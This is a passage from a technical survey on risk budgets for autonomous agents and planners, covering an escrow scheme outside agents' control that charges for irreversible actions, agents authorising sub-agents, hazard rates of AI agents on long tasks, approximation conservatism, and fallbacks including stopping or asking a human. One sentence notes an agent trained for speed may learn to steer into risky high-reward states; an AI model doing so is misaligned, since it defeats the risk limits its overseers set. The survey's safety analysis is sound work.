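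*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a similar check for language-model agents, except that it compares the estimated risk of the next step with the whole remaining budget. The agent takes the step if its risk is within the budget, then stops if the budget is used up. If the risk exceeds the budget, the agent draws another action and repeats the check. The agent can therefore use the whole remaining budget on one valuable action, which an equal share would forbid, but it can also waste it all on the first risky action it draws.

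### The escrow theorem

An agent that chooses its next action in light of the last one might seem to need a more complicated guarantee than a running total. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves that it does not. In her scheme, software outside the agents' control holds the risk budget in escrow and deducts a charge before each irreversible action. Let $H_i$ be the event that action i causes the harm, $a_i$ the charge for it, and $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ everything the software knows beforehand, including how the agent came to choose the action. The theorem has two conditions:

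$$\Pr(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i a_i \le \Delta \quad \text{in every run}.$$

The proof for the first n actions takes one line:

$$\Pr(H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(H_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\Big] \le \Delta.$$

The first step is the union bound. The second writes the overall probability of an event as the average of its probability over everything one might know beforehand. The third replaces each probability with its charge, which is at least as large. The last holds because the total charge in any run stays within the budget. Since the result is true for every n, it's also true for a run without a fixed end.

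The proof relies on the union bound, so the actions don't have to be independent. It also holds however the agent chooses its actions and whenever it stops, because the risk deducted for each action only has to be correct for the situation in which the agent acts. This is the running total that soft suppression and shields needed. It deducts each risk in full, unlike the optimistic shield's tally of incurred risk. Wang notes that it resembles alpha-spending in statistics, where a researcher divides one total allowance for false positives among many tests.

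The first condition is demanding. Suppose there is a 0.6% chance that a deletion tool is faulty, and a faulty tool always destroys the wrong records. The first deletion uses 0.6% of the risk budget. If the agent can check the result and finds that it is correct, the tool works, and the second deletion uses none of the budget. If the agent can't check, the second deletion uses another 0.6%, which brings the total to 1.2%. A budget of 1% then rules it out, although the chance of any harm from the two deletions together is only 0.6%. If an error message raises the chance of a fault to 5%, the agent has to deduct 5%, whatever the tool's usual record, because a deduction that is right on average can be too low for the actions an agent selects.

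The timing of charges to the risk budget also matters. Wang's agents create other agents to explore possible solutions, and most of these work in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't cause the specified harm. Her scheme charges only for giving one of them the authority to act, not for creating them. In a simulation with a 5% budget and a 1% charge, charging at creation limited the parent to five candidates. Charging only for the candidate it used let it compare fourteen, which raised the average value of the result, net of computing costs, by 5.75%.

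### Agents that authorise other agents

The number of steps in a run is harder to foresee when agents can give authority to others, which can then do the same. Wang analyses this with a branching process, the kind of model that describes whether a family name dies out. Each authorised agent causes harm with probability p and authorises a random number of others, R on average. All these events are independent. Let h be the probability that an agent and all its descendants never cause harm. For that, the agent itself must be harmless, and so must the family of every agent it authorises. If the number it authorises follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, this gives

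$$h = (1-p)\,e^{-R(1-h)}.$$

The equation can have more than one solution, and the largest one between 0 and 1 is the right one. The total chance of harm, 1 − h, changes form when R reaches 1:

| Average number authorised per agent, R | Total risk when p is small | p = 0.5% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about p/(1 − R) | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | about √(2p) | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | approaches a fixed floor | 51.86% | 51.10% |

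If each agent authorises an average of 0.6 further agents (R = 0.6), the family has 2.5 authorised agents on average, so the total risk is about 2.5 times that of one agent. If R is 1.4, there is a 51.1% chance that the family never dies out. A family that never dies out keeps repeating the same small risk, so it is certain to cause harm eventually. Making each agent 500 times safer therefore barely changes the total risk.

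Only agents that receive authority count towards R. If each authorised agent creates three others, R stays below 1 as long as fewer than a third of them receive authority on average. If each authorised agent uses r of the budget, the expected total is r/(1 − R), which fits a budget of Δ only if R is at most 1 − r/Δ. When r is 0.1% and Δ is 1%, R can be at most 0.9. Even then, an unusually large family of agents can far exceed the budget, so the escrow still has to refuse authority when the budget runs out. With the escrow in place, the theorem holds for any R.

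Real families of agents are finite, and limiting their depth removes the floor on total risk, though most of the risk may remain. Real agents also share models and tools. Wang notes that if a shared defect causes harm with some fixed probability, the total risk is at least that probability, however safe each agent is otherwise. She treats the risk model as a diagnostic, not a description of deployed systems.

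### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

The compounding formula assumes the same risk at every step. The best data on how AI agents' performance changes with task length concern task failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the research organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

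If an agent's failure rate is constant over a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Ord considered this close enough to 32%, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% lengths were generally four to six times the 80% lengths, whereas a constant rate would make them about three times as long.

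Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data, which lets the failure rate rise or fall with length:

$$\Pr(\text{success on a task of length } t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

A k of 1 means a constant hazard rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

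But the curve can't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and agents have a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. The average success rate is 50% for one-hour tasks and 41% for two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would predict 25% for two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a failure rate that rises during each task can produce the same curve.

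Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's data in this way and found no sign of a falling rate. For the five most capable models in an older release of the data, the results pointed to a rising rate. In a newer release, the evidence for a rise was weaker, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

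Even this analysis assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. In another experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model made an error in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger effect at lengths of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second.

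Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that earlier errors had contributed to later ones in 20% to 48% of those runs, depending on the benchmark.

Splitting a long task into shorter ones can reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) goes much further, dividing a task into the smallest possible steps and treating a badly formatted answer as a warning that the reasoning may be wrong too. A system needs an error rate below about 0.00007% per step to have at least a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

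Applying a 1% risk budget requires knowing the shape of these curves where success is nearly certain, but the data provide little evidence about that region. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Weibull and logistic curves predict results on unseen tasks about equally well. Yet Ord notes that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's logistic one.

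An agent can fail a task without causing irreversible harm, or cause such harm and still pass. An agent that gives up halfway through clearing a database and reports an error has failed, but it may have destroyed nothing. An agent that clears the database but also deletes the only copy of some other records can pass if the test checks only whether the database was cleared. The rate of irreversible harm could therefore be much lower or higher than the rate of failure, and could change differently over a run. Zhao's experiments are still a reason to measure the rate of harm in runs as long as the intended ones, since an action that is safe 99.99% of the time in short tests may be less safe near the end of a long run.

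## How much a safe approximation gives up

A common objection to risk budgets is that the approximations a computer can solve are too cautious. A planner with a 1% budget may take only a small fraction of that risk and give up valuable actions that the budget would have allowed. Engineers use the term "conservatism" for the gap between the risk allowed and the risk taken. This gap varies greatly between approximations, and a large gap does not always mean a large loss of value.

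### When the union bound is accurate

Most planners satisfy a joint chance constraint by keeping the sum of the risks at single steps within the budget. Suppose each of 100 steps gets 0.01% of a 1% budget. If the steps fail independently, the true chance of harm is

$$1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.995\%,$$

so hardly any of the budget goes to waste. But suppose the steps are 100 deletions that all rely on the same backup system, which has a 0.01% chance of having silently failed. Either every deletion destroys data or none does. The sum of the risks is still 1%, but the true chance of harm is 0.01%, a hundredth of the budget.

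Ono and colleagues show that when the budget is split equally among N steps, the bound leaves none of it unused if no two steps can fail together, and (N − 1)/N of it unused if they always fail together. They argue that most practical problems are closer to the first case. For example, a vehicle that hits one obstacle usually can't also hit another. If the steps are independent, the unused part is roughly half the square of the budget, which is negligible when the budget is small. But if a shared cause makes 100 steps fail together, the true risk is a hundredth of the budget, however small the budget is.

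In one test, a vehicle had to get past a randomly placed obstacle in ten steps with a 1% risk budget. The average chance of failure was 0.96% when the planner optimised the division of risk among the steps, and 0.022% when it divided the risk equally. The equal division left 98% of the budget unused, mainly because it reserved risk for steps where the vehicle didn't need it. The union bound doesn't explain the difference, since both versions used it.

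Even so, the equal division cost only 9% more, because the vehicle's position errors were normally distributed, and a slightly wider margin then makes a failure far less likely. Unused risk matters more in the hundred tasks. Almost every 0.01 percentage point of wasted budget means one fewer quick deletion, so an approximation that wasted nine tenths of the budget would cut the gain from 82 units to 10.

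The optimised planner sometimes stayed further below its limit. On three simulated flights with a 0.01% limit on the chance of entering a no-fly zone, its chance was less than 0.003%. Its flights cost 10% to 13% more than those of a planner that ignored uncertainty, but that planner had a 23% to 37% chance of entering a zone.

### Dividing time too finely

The union bound is much less accurate when the steps are slices of a continuous movement. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% chance of drifting into a forbidden area and staying there for one second. A planner that adds up the risk at each check counts 1% if it checks the vehicle's position once in that second, 10% if it checks ten times, and 100% if it checks 100 times, although the movement is the same. If it checks less often, it can miss the vehicle crossing a corner of the forbidden area between two checks. *On The Evaluation of Collision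 Probability along a Path* (2023) finds that the gap between the bound and the true probability grows when the planner divides a path too finely.

Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, tested the union bound on 50 simulated plans for a car. The average chance of a collision was 3.2%, and the bound overestimated it by an average of 48 percentage points. Their alternative counts the probability of entering an obstacle during each interval, instead of the probability of being inside one at each check. It overestimated the risk by 0.6 points on average and took about 0.3 seconds to compute, compared with 39 seconds for 1,000 simulated runs. However, it is not a guaranteed upper limit in practice, and it was noticeably too low for 14% of the plans.

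Another correction is Hunter's inequality, which subtracts the probability that neighbouring events happen together. With ten checks in the example above, the sum is 10%, and subtracting nine overlaps of 1% each leaves the correct 1%. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) uses both inequalities to bound the risk over continuous time. Its bounds are more accurate than the usual sum and take less computation than plain simulation.

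For irreversible harm, a planner can also avoid double counting by counting only the first time the harm occurs. In the backup example, the first deletion would use 0.01% of the budget and the other 99 would use none. But this requires knowing that the deletions share a cause, whereas the simple sum is safe without that knowledge.

### Comparison with the exact optimum

Schmid and colleagues compared their exact method with planning based on the union bound. In one test, a vehicle had to stay as close as possible to a fixed point while avoiding forbidden areas with 90% probability. They tuned both methods to a true probability of 90%, and the exact method's cost was 4% lower. In a harder layout, where the lowest-cost positions were forbidden and the required probability was 60%, it was 29% lower.

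Another test involved irreversible harm. The planner had to catch as many fish as possible in 100 periods, with at least a 75% chance of keeping the stock above a level from which it would almost never recover. Under the union bound, no policy satisfied the constraint. For comparison, Schmid and colleagues kept a penalty for every period below that level but measured the risk exactly. The resulting policy caught 122 units of fish, while the exact method caught 130.

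Some of the exact method's advantage comes from behaviour that few people would want. Once the vehicle had entered a forbidden area, it carried on through under the exact policy, since the constraint was already broken, but left as fast as it could under the other policy. In the fishery, when the stock was at high risk of collapse, the exact policy tried to catch whatever remained.

The union bound can also rank policies in the wrong order. Schmid and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and remaining so. The bound counts this as 30% because it adds the 10% risk at each step. A second policy has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step, which the bound counts as 20%. A planner using the bound would choose the second policy, although it is twice as likely to become unsafe.

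These tests allowed risks of 10% to 40%, so they are weak evidence about a 1% budget. Schmid and colleagues note that the gap disappears as the probability of safety approaches 100%, if that level is attainable. The gap does disappear in percentage points, but when failures share a cause, the approximation can still leave nearly all of a small budget unused.

### Margins for unknown distributions

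Some harms occur when a quantity crosses a limit, so the planner needs a safety margin. Suppose an agent moves money out of an account that must also cover withdrawals the agent can't predict exactly. If the account runs out of money, the owner misses a payment and permanently loses a lease. The agent knows the mean and standard deviation of the withdrawals and has to decide how much more than the mean to leave in the account.

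If the withdrawals follow a normal distribution, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations keeps the risk at 1%. If the agent knows nothing about the shape of the distribution, it can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Pr(X \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives k = √99, or 9.95. For distributions with a single peak, Priore, Bidram and Oishi (2022), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, use a tighter bound with 4/(9(1 + k²)) on the right-hand side. They acknowledge that it can be hard to check whether a distribution has only one peak.

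| What the agent assumes about the shape | Margin for a 1% risk | Margin for a 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 66.7 |
| Nothing | 9.95 | 100 |

The last column applies if the agent divides a 1% budget equally among 100 occasions. The margin then becomes 60% wider under the normal distribution but ten times as wide under Cantelli's inequality. An approximation that is overly cautious but usable for one decision can therefore be useless for a long series of them.

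Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that Cantelli's inequality is much too conservative when the errors are normal. With a margin of 9.95, the true risk would then be about 10⁻²³. But the inequality is exact for some distributions, such as one with a 1% chance of a withdrawal 9.95 standard deviations above the mean and a 99% chance of a withdrawal slightly below it. Irreversible harm can easily have this shape, with nothing unusual in 99 cases and an enormous loss in the hundredth. An agent that wrongly assumed a normal distribution and kept a margin of 2.33 could face a risk of up to 15.6%. The margin is wide because the distribution is unknown, and better data would reduce it. All three margins also depend on the mean and standard deviation being right.

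### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint depends on whether a plan exceeds a limit, but not on how much. This makes optimisation difficult because the set of acceptable plans may have gaps and dents where a planner can get stuck. One solution is to limit the average of the worst outcomes instead.

Let Z be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the limit, so that harm occurs if Z is above zero. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average of Z over the worst share α of outcomes. An equivalent formula is

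$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t \Big(t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - t,\, 0)\big]\Big).$$

The planner requires the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes to be within the limit. If α is 1%, the mildest of the worst 1% of outcomes is no worse than their average, so it is also within the limit. The other 99% of outcomes are milder still, so they are within it too. The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore at most 1%, as the chance constraint requires.

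If Z is a convex function of the plan, the CVaR constraint is convex too, and standard methods can find the best plan. Nemirovski and Shapiro showed in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006) that the CVaR constraint is the least conservative of a broad family of convex substitutes for the chance constraint.

For the account with normal withdrawals, CVaR requires a margin of 2.67 standard deviations instead of 2.33. The true risk falls to 0.39%, so more than half of the risk budget goes unused, but the margin is only 15% wider. The difference is greater when rare outcomes are very bad. Suppose a plan has a 0.5% chance of going 1,000 dollars over the limit and otherwise stays 100 dollars below it. This satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but the worst 1% of outcomes average 450 dollars over the limit. CVaR would allow the plan only if it normally stayed at least 1,000 dollars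 below the limit.

CVaR makes little sense for a harm that either happens or doesn't, because the planner has to invent amounts to average. If harm scores +1 and no harm scores −1, the constraint lets the agent use only half of the budget, so in the hundred tasks it would gain 50 units instead of 82. Different scores would give a different answer, and the planner doesn't need scores, because it can add up the probabilities directly.

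For continuous movement, CVaR can replace the union bound. In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) apply CVaR to the largest violation during a run, so using smaller time steps doesn't count the same violation twice. They estimate CVaR from simulated runs and prove that their solutions approach the optimum of the CVaR problem as the number of runs grows.

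### The scenario approach

Sampling can also replace assumptions about the shape of a distribution. In the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi developed in the 2000s, the planner draws possible futures at random and finds the best plan that is safe in all of them.

For the account, this means drawing N withdrawals and leaving enough money for the largest. The risk can still exceed 1%, but only if every draw falls below the 99th percentile of withdrawals, which has a probability of 0.99^N. To make this less likely than one in a million, the agent needs 1,375 draws.

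More samples are necessary when the plan has more adjustable parts. For a convex problem with d numbers to choose, an allowed risk of ε and a probability β of an unlucky sample, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\Big).$$

With ten numbers to choose, a 1% risk and the same one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky sample, this gives 4,764 draws.

Such high confidence usually makes the plan much safer than necessary. Planning for the largest of 1,375 sampled withdrawals leaves an average risk of 1/1,376, or about 0.07%, which is 7% of the budget. If the agent accepts a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, it needs only 299 draws, and the average risk rises to 0.33%. Even the larger sample is less conservative than Cantelli's inequality if the withdrawals are normally distributed, because the largest of them will be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean,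 a third of Cantelli's margin.

Ono and colleagues also tested a method that limits the share of sampled futures in which the plan fails. This method produces unsafe plans when it uses too few samples. With 100 samples and a 1% risk budget, the true chance of failure averaged 12.4%, because the planner found plans that suited those particular samples. Using 300 samples took 77 minutes for a single case, and using 1,000 exceeded the computer's memory.

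### Recovering unused risk

Barbosa and Löfberg's method, from April 2026, reallocates risk while the system is running. At each decision, the planner looks ten steps ahead and chooses the vehicle's next movements together with a risk limit for each step. It also picks one of 125 rules for correcting deviations from the planned path. A stronger correction keeps the vehicle closer to the path, so the same risk limit requires a narrower margin, but it takes more effort. Optimising the limits and the rule together is normally a non-convex problem. The method avoids this by choosing from a fixed list of rules and replacing the normal-distribution formula with convex approximations designed to be conservative.

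In a simulation with a total limit of 15%, the fastest version took an average of 0.31 seconds per decision without an obstacle and 0.35 seconds with one. Trying all 125 rules separately took 1.4 seconds without an obstacle and 224 seconds with one. Barbosa and Löfberg did not compare the method with a fixed division, so their results don't show how much value reallocation recovers. The 15% limit also resets at every decision. To enforce a budget for the whole run, the planner would have to deduct the risk already taken, as the truck planner of Huang and colleagues does.

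A planner can also measure how cautious its approximation is and correct for it. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) describes a planner that finds a path around enlarged obstacles, then simulates it to estimate the true chance of a collision. If the path is safer than necessary, the planner shrinks the obstacles and tries again. This works well when the limit on collision risk is a few percent. For a limit of one in a million, even a million simulated runs would contain only about one collision, too few for a reliable estimate.

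### Compared with zero tolerance

In the hundred tasks, a planner that uses the union bound gains 82 units, one that uses the crude version of CVaR gains 50, and a zero-tolerance shield gains nothing.

The difference is sometimes smaller. In the drone test by Heck and colleagues, a 1% budget gave the greedy agent hardly more freedom than zero tolerance did. Zero tolerance also gives up little when the worst case is limited, as with the water tank, whose inflow had a known maximum. If the inflow were normally distributed, no margin would be enough, because any amount would be possible. Lew and colleagues point out that a constraint that must hold with certainty is then infeasible.

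## What to do when no action fits the budget

Soft suppression always returns an action because it only changes the probabilities of the available actions. But with a shield or a planner that has a risk budget, every action may exceed the limit. The agent still has to do something, even if it only waits, and the right response depends on why no action fits.

### Four causes

The budget can be too small from the start. Suppose the only copy of some records is on a failing disk, and the safest way to rescue them, copying them immediately, has a 3% chance of losing them. With a budget of 1%, no policy is acceptable, including doing nothing, since the disk will eventually fail.

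An early choice can also use up a budget that was large enough for the whole job. Suppose an agent with a 1% budget makes a quick deletion with a 0.9% risk, then reaches a required step with a risk of at least 0.3%. If it had deleted by a slow, safe method instead, it could have finished the job with a total risk of 0.3%.

A planner can run out of actions that fit the budget when the world changes in a way its model left out. For example, making a copy before each deletion is slow but safe until the backup service breaks down, and then even that method has a 2% risk. If the model had included such breakdowns, the planner could have set aside part of the budget for them.

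The solver may fail to find a policy that fits the budget even though one exists, because it runs out of time or its approximation is too cautious. In the fishery test of Schmid and colleagues, for example, the union bound ruled out every policy, although the exact method found a good one.

### Testing for feasibility

A constraint is feasible if at least one policy satisfies it. To test a risk budget, one ignores the reward, computes the policy with the lowest chance of harm, and compares that chance with the budget. In the notation used for shields, a run of T steps from state $s_1$ is feasible exactly if

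$$V_T(s_1) \le \Delta.$$

The test takes fairly little computation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that working backwards from the last step finds the policy with the lowest expected cost in time proportional to the number of steps times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The same calculation gives the lowest risk if the cost counts a harm event that can happen only once.

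The lowest achievable risk is the smallest budget that at least one action can fit. For the failing disk it is 3%, so the operator can decide whether to raise the budget to 3% or look for another method.

Repeating the test during a run helps identify why the planner has no plan. If the lowest achievable risk from the current state fits within the remaining budget, the solver has failed to find a plan that exists. If that risk exceeds the budget and the model hasn't changed, the cause is an earlier choice or an unlucky outcome. If it exceeds the budget only after someone updates the model, the cause is a change in the world.

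### Keeping a plan available

A planner is recursively feasible if taking the first action of an acceptable plan always leaves it with an acceptable plan at the next step. This property is easy to lose in model predictive control, which plans over a short window of future steps and replans after every action. Stochastic model predictive control accounts for random disturbances and often uses chance constraints to limit their effects.

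Suppose a rover that plans three steps ahead, with a 1% limit on risk, comes to a canyon too steep to reverse out of. The first three steps inside are safe, but the fourth crosses a rockfall with a 5% chance of destroying the rover. At the entrance, the rover plans only over the safe steps, so it drives in. One step later, its planning range includes the rockfall, and no plan meets the 1% limit.

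A longer window would help only with shorter canyons. Ayton and Williams (2018) note in *Vulcan* that moving-window methods can respect a risk limit within the window, but do not guarantee feasibility unless they also estimate the risk beyond it. The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a state from which the agent can stay within its remaining budget. The truck planner of Huang and colleagues similarly always reserves enough risk for an emergency stop. However, finding suitable end states may require searching a very large state space. If the disturbances are normally distributed, a large enough one can also push a vehicle out of any bounded safe region, so recursive feasibility can hold only with high probability.

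Replanning with the wrong budget can make a feasible problem look infeasible. A policy within a 1% risk budget can include a rare state where the risk is 30%. If the agent reaches that state and plans again with a limit of 1%, it finds no policy that qualifies, even though the original policy met the budget with that state included. An agent that carries an allowance for each state, as in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, would reach that state with an allowance of 30%.

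Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, looks for dead ends before the agent sets out. It samples possible runs up to the last step, concentrating on the promising ones. For each run without a failure, let S be the probability of surviving all of its steps. Vulcan accepts the run only if

$$\frac{1-S}{S} \le \Delta.$$

Ayton and Williams prove that if every failure-free run under a policy passes, the policy's total risk is within Δ. If a run does not pass, Vulcan deletes the run's last action. If this leaves a state with no actions, Vulcan deletes the action that led there, and so on backwards. In the canyon, the deletions would continue back to the entrance, where the rover can still take another route.

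The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. In the hundred tasks, it would allow 81 quick actions instead of 82, because the 82nd raises the left-hand side to 1.005%. On problems small enough to solve exactly, Vulcan's policies were on average a few percent worse than the best ones. Vulcan found a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes. But if the search stops early, the guarantee covers only the states explored so far, so the agent may still reach a state with no acceptable action.

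### How hard the problem is to solve

Some versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that any method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems. The table lists the main versions. "Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of states.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
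| Check whether any policy keeps a harm event within the budget | Polynomial |
| Find the best such policy, with random choices allowed | Polynomial |
| Find the best such policy without random choices | NP-hard, but a close approximation is possible |
| Find any policy that keeps the total cost below a limit with a stated probability | NP-hard, but possible if the policy may slightly exceed the limits |

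The third task is hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which means choosing among items of different values and weights without exceeding a total weight. The hundred tasks are easy because every quick action gains 1 unit. If the gains varied as well as the risks, choosing the best set of actions would be a knapsack problem. That problem is easier if the agent may choose at random, because it can take one last action with just enough probability to use up the rest of the budget.

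A limit on total cost is harder still, because the planner has to track the cost so far, which can take an enormous number of values. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard when costs must stay within a limit at every moment, even with one state and two actions.

Khonji gives an approximation scheme for policies without random choices. The policy it finds always stays within the risk budget and earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward. The scheme runs in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε. For each state, it rounds the possible future rewards to a manageable number of levels and records the lowest risk at which the agent can reach each level. It then picks the highest level whose risk fits the budget. Because the scheme rounds rewards and not risks, rounding may reduce the reward but can't make the policy exceed the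 budget.

The scheme assumes that rewards are non-negative and that transitions are "local", meaning that at each step, any state can share possible later states with only a small, fixed number of other states. An open map usually violates locality because many routes lead to the same place. McMahan removed the locality assumption in 2024 for limits on expected cost, which include a budget for a harm event that can happen only once.

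*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for chance constraints on total cost. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but it may exceed both the cost limit and the permitted probability by a small amount ε. With a 1% budget, ε has to be well below one percentage point for the guarantee to be useful. The bound on computing time grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, so reducing ε from 1 point to 0.1 multiplies it by 1,000 or more. The bound also grows with at least the seventh power of the number of steps, so the method can still be far too slow for long runs.

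### Taking the least risk, or paying for the excess

If the solver fails, the agent can often continue with the last plan that met the budget, as long as the model still holds. Otherwise, the most obvious fallback is the least risky action. This should be the first step of the safest policy for the rest of the run, which may not be the action with the lowest immediate risk. Suppose the failing disk has a 0.5% chance of dying each hour. An agent that compares only single steps will wait, because 0.5% is less than the 3% risk of copying. After ten hours, it has run a 4.9% risk of losing the records and still has to copy them.

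An automatic fallback also weakens the guarantee, because the chance of harm can reach the budget plus whatever risk the agent takes under the fallback. If training rewards the agent for finishing quickly, it may learn to reach states where the only remaining option is risky but high-reward. To prevent this, the planner has to count the fallback's risk when it decides whether to enter such a state.

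Another option is to relax the constraint and subtract a penalty for exceeding it. It matters what the penalty applies to. Suppose the budget is 1% and there are three policies:

| Policy | Chance of harm | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 0 |
| Moderate | 1% | 4 |
| Bold | 2% | 10 |

The moderate policy is the best one within the budget. As in the hundred tasks, a planner that subtracts M times the whole chance of harm never chooses it. The planner chooses the bold policy when M is below 500 and the cautious one when M is above 500. Ayton and Williams give a similar example. If the penalty applies only to risk above 1%, the planner chooses the moderate policy for any M over 600. When every policy exceeds the budget, a planner with a sufficiently large M chooses the one with the smallest excess. With a smaller M, the planner can accept more risk in exchange for more reward, which the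 budget was meant to prevent.

### Stopping

When an agent has run out of safe options, stopping is often the natural choice, but a planner should treat it as an action with its own risk, including the risk of leaving a job half finished. In the hundred tasks, an agent that stops leaves some old databases in place and harms nobody. But a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. If the agent with the failing disk stops on Friday evening and nobody looks at it for 60 hours, the records have a 26% chance of being lost, compared with 3% if the agent had copied them at once.

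*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that can abstain but have nobody to ask. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts, with a possibly unlimited loss, or abstains, which always earns zero. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. The paper's algorithm acts only in situations similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic, and it gradually learns when acting is worthwhile. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn safely. By fixing the payoff of abstaining at zero, the paper assumes that abstaining is a safe fallback, and that assumption would be wrong for the failing disk.

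### Asking a human

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the product of these chances over all rounds is the chance of a safe run. The agent never observes these chances. It aims to be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

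In general, an agent that can ask its mentor only a limited number of questions cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

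Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The problem must also satisfy what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which means that using the mentor's action from one situation in a similar one adds risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The agent predicts the mentor's action and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts on the prediction. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions. The number of wrong predictions is limited because the policy is learnable, and each wrong prediction adds at most L times the threshold to the risk. With a suitable threshold, the total added risk approaches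 zero as the run gets longer.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to MDPs, where the agent's actions affect which situations it meets later and nobody resets it after a mistake. They prove that its average reward per step also approaches the mentor's. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation and the run has T steps, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on both the share of steps at which the agent asks and the added chance of catastrophe shrink in proportion to

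$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

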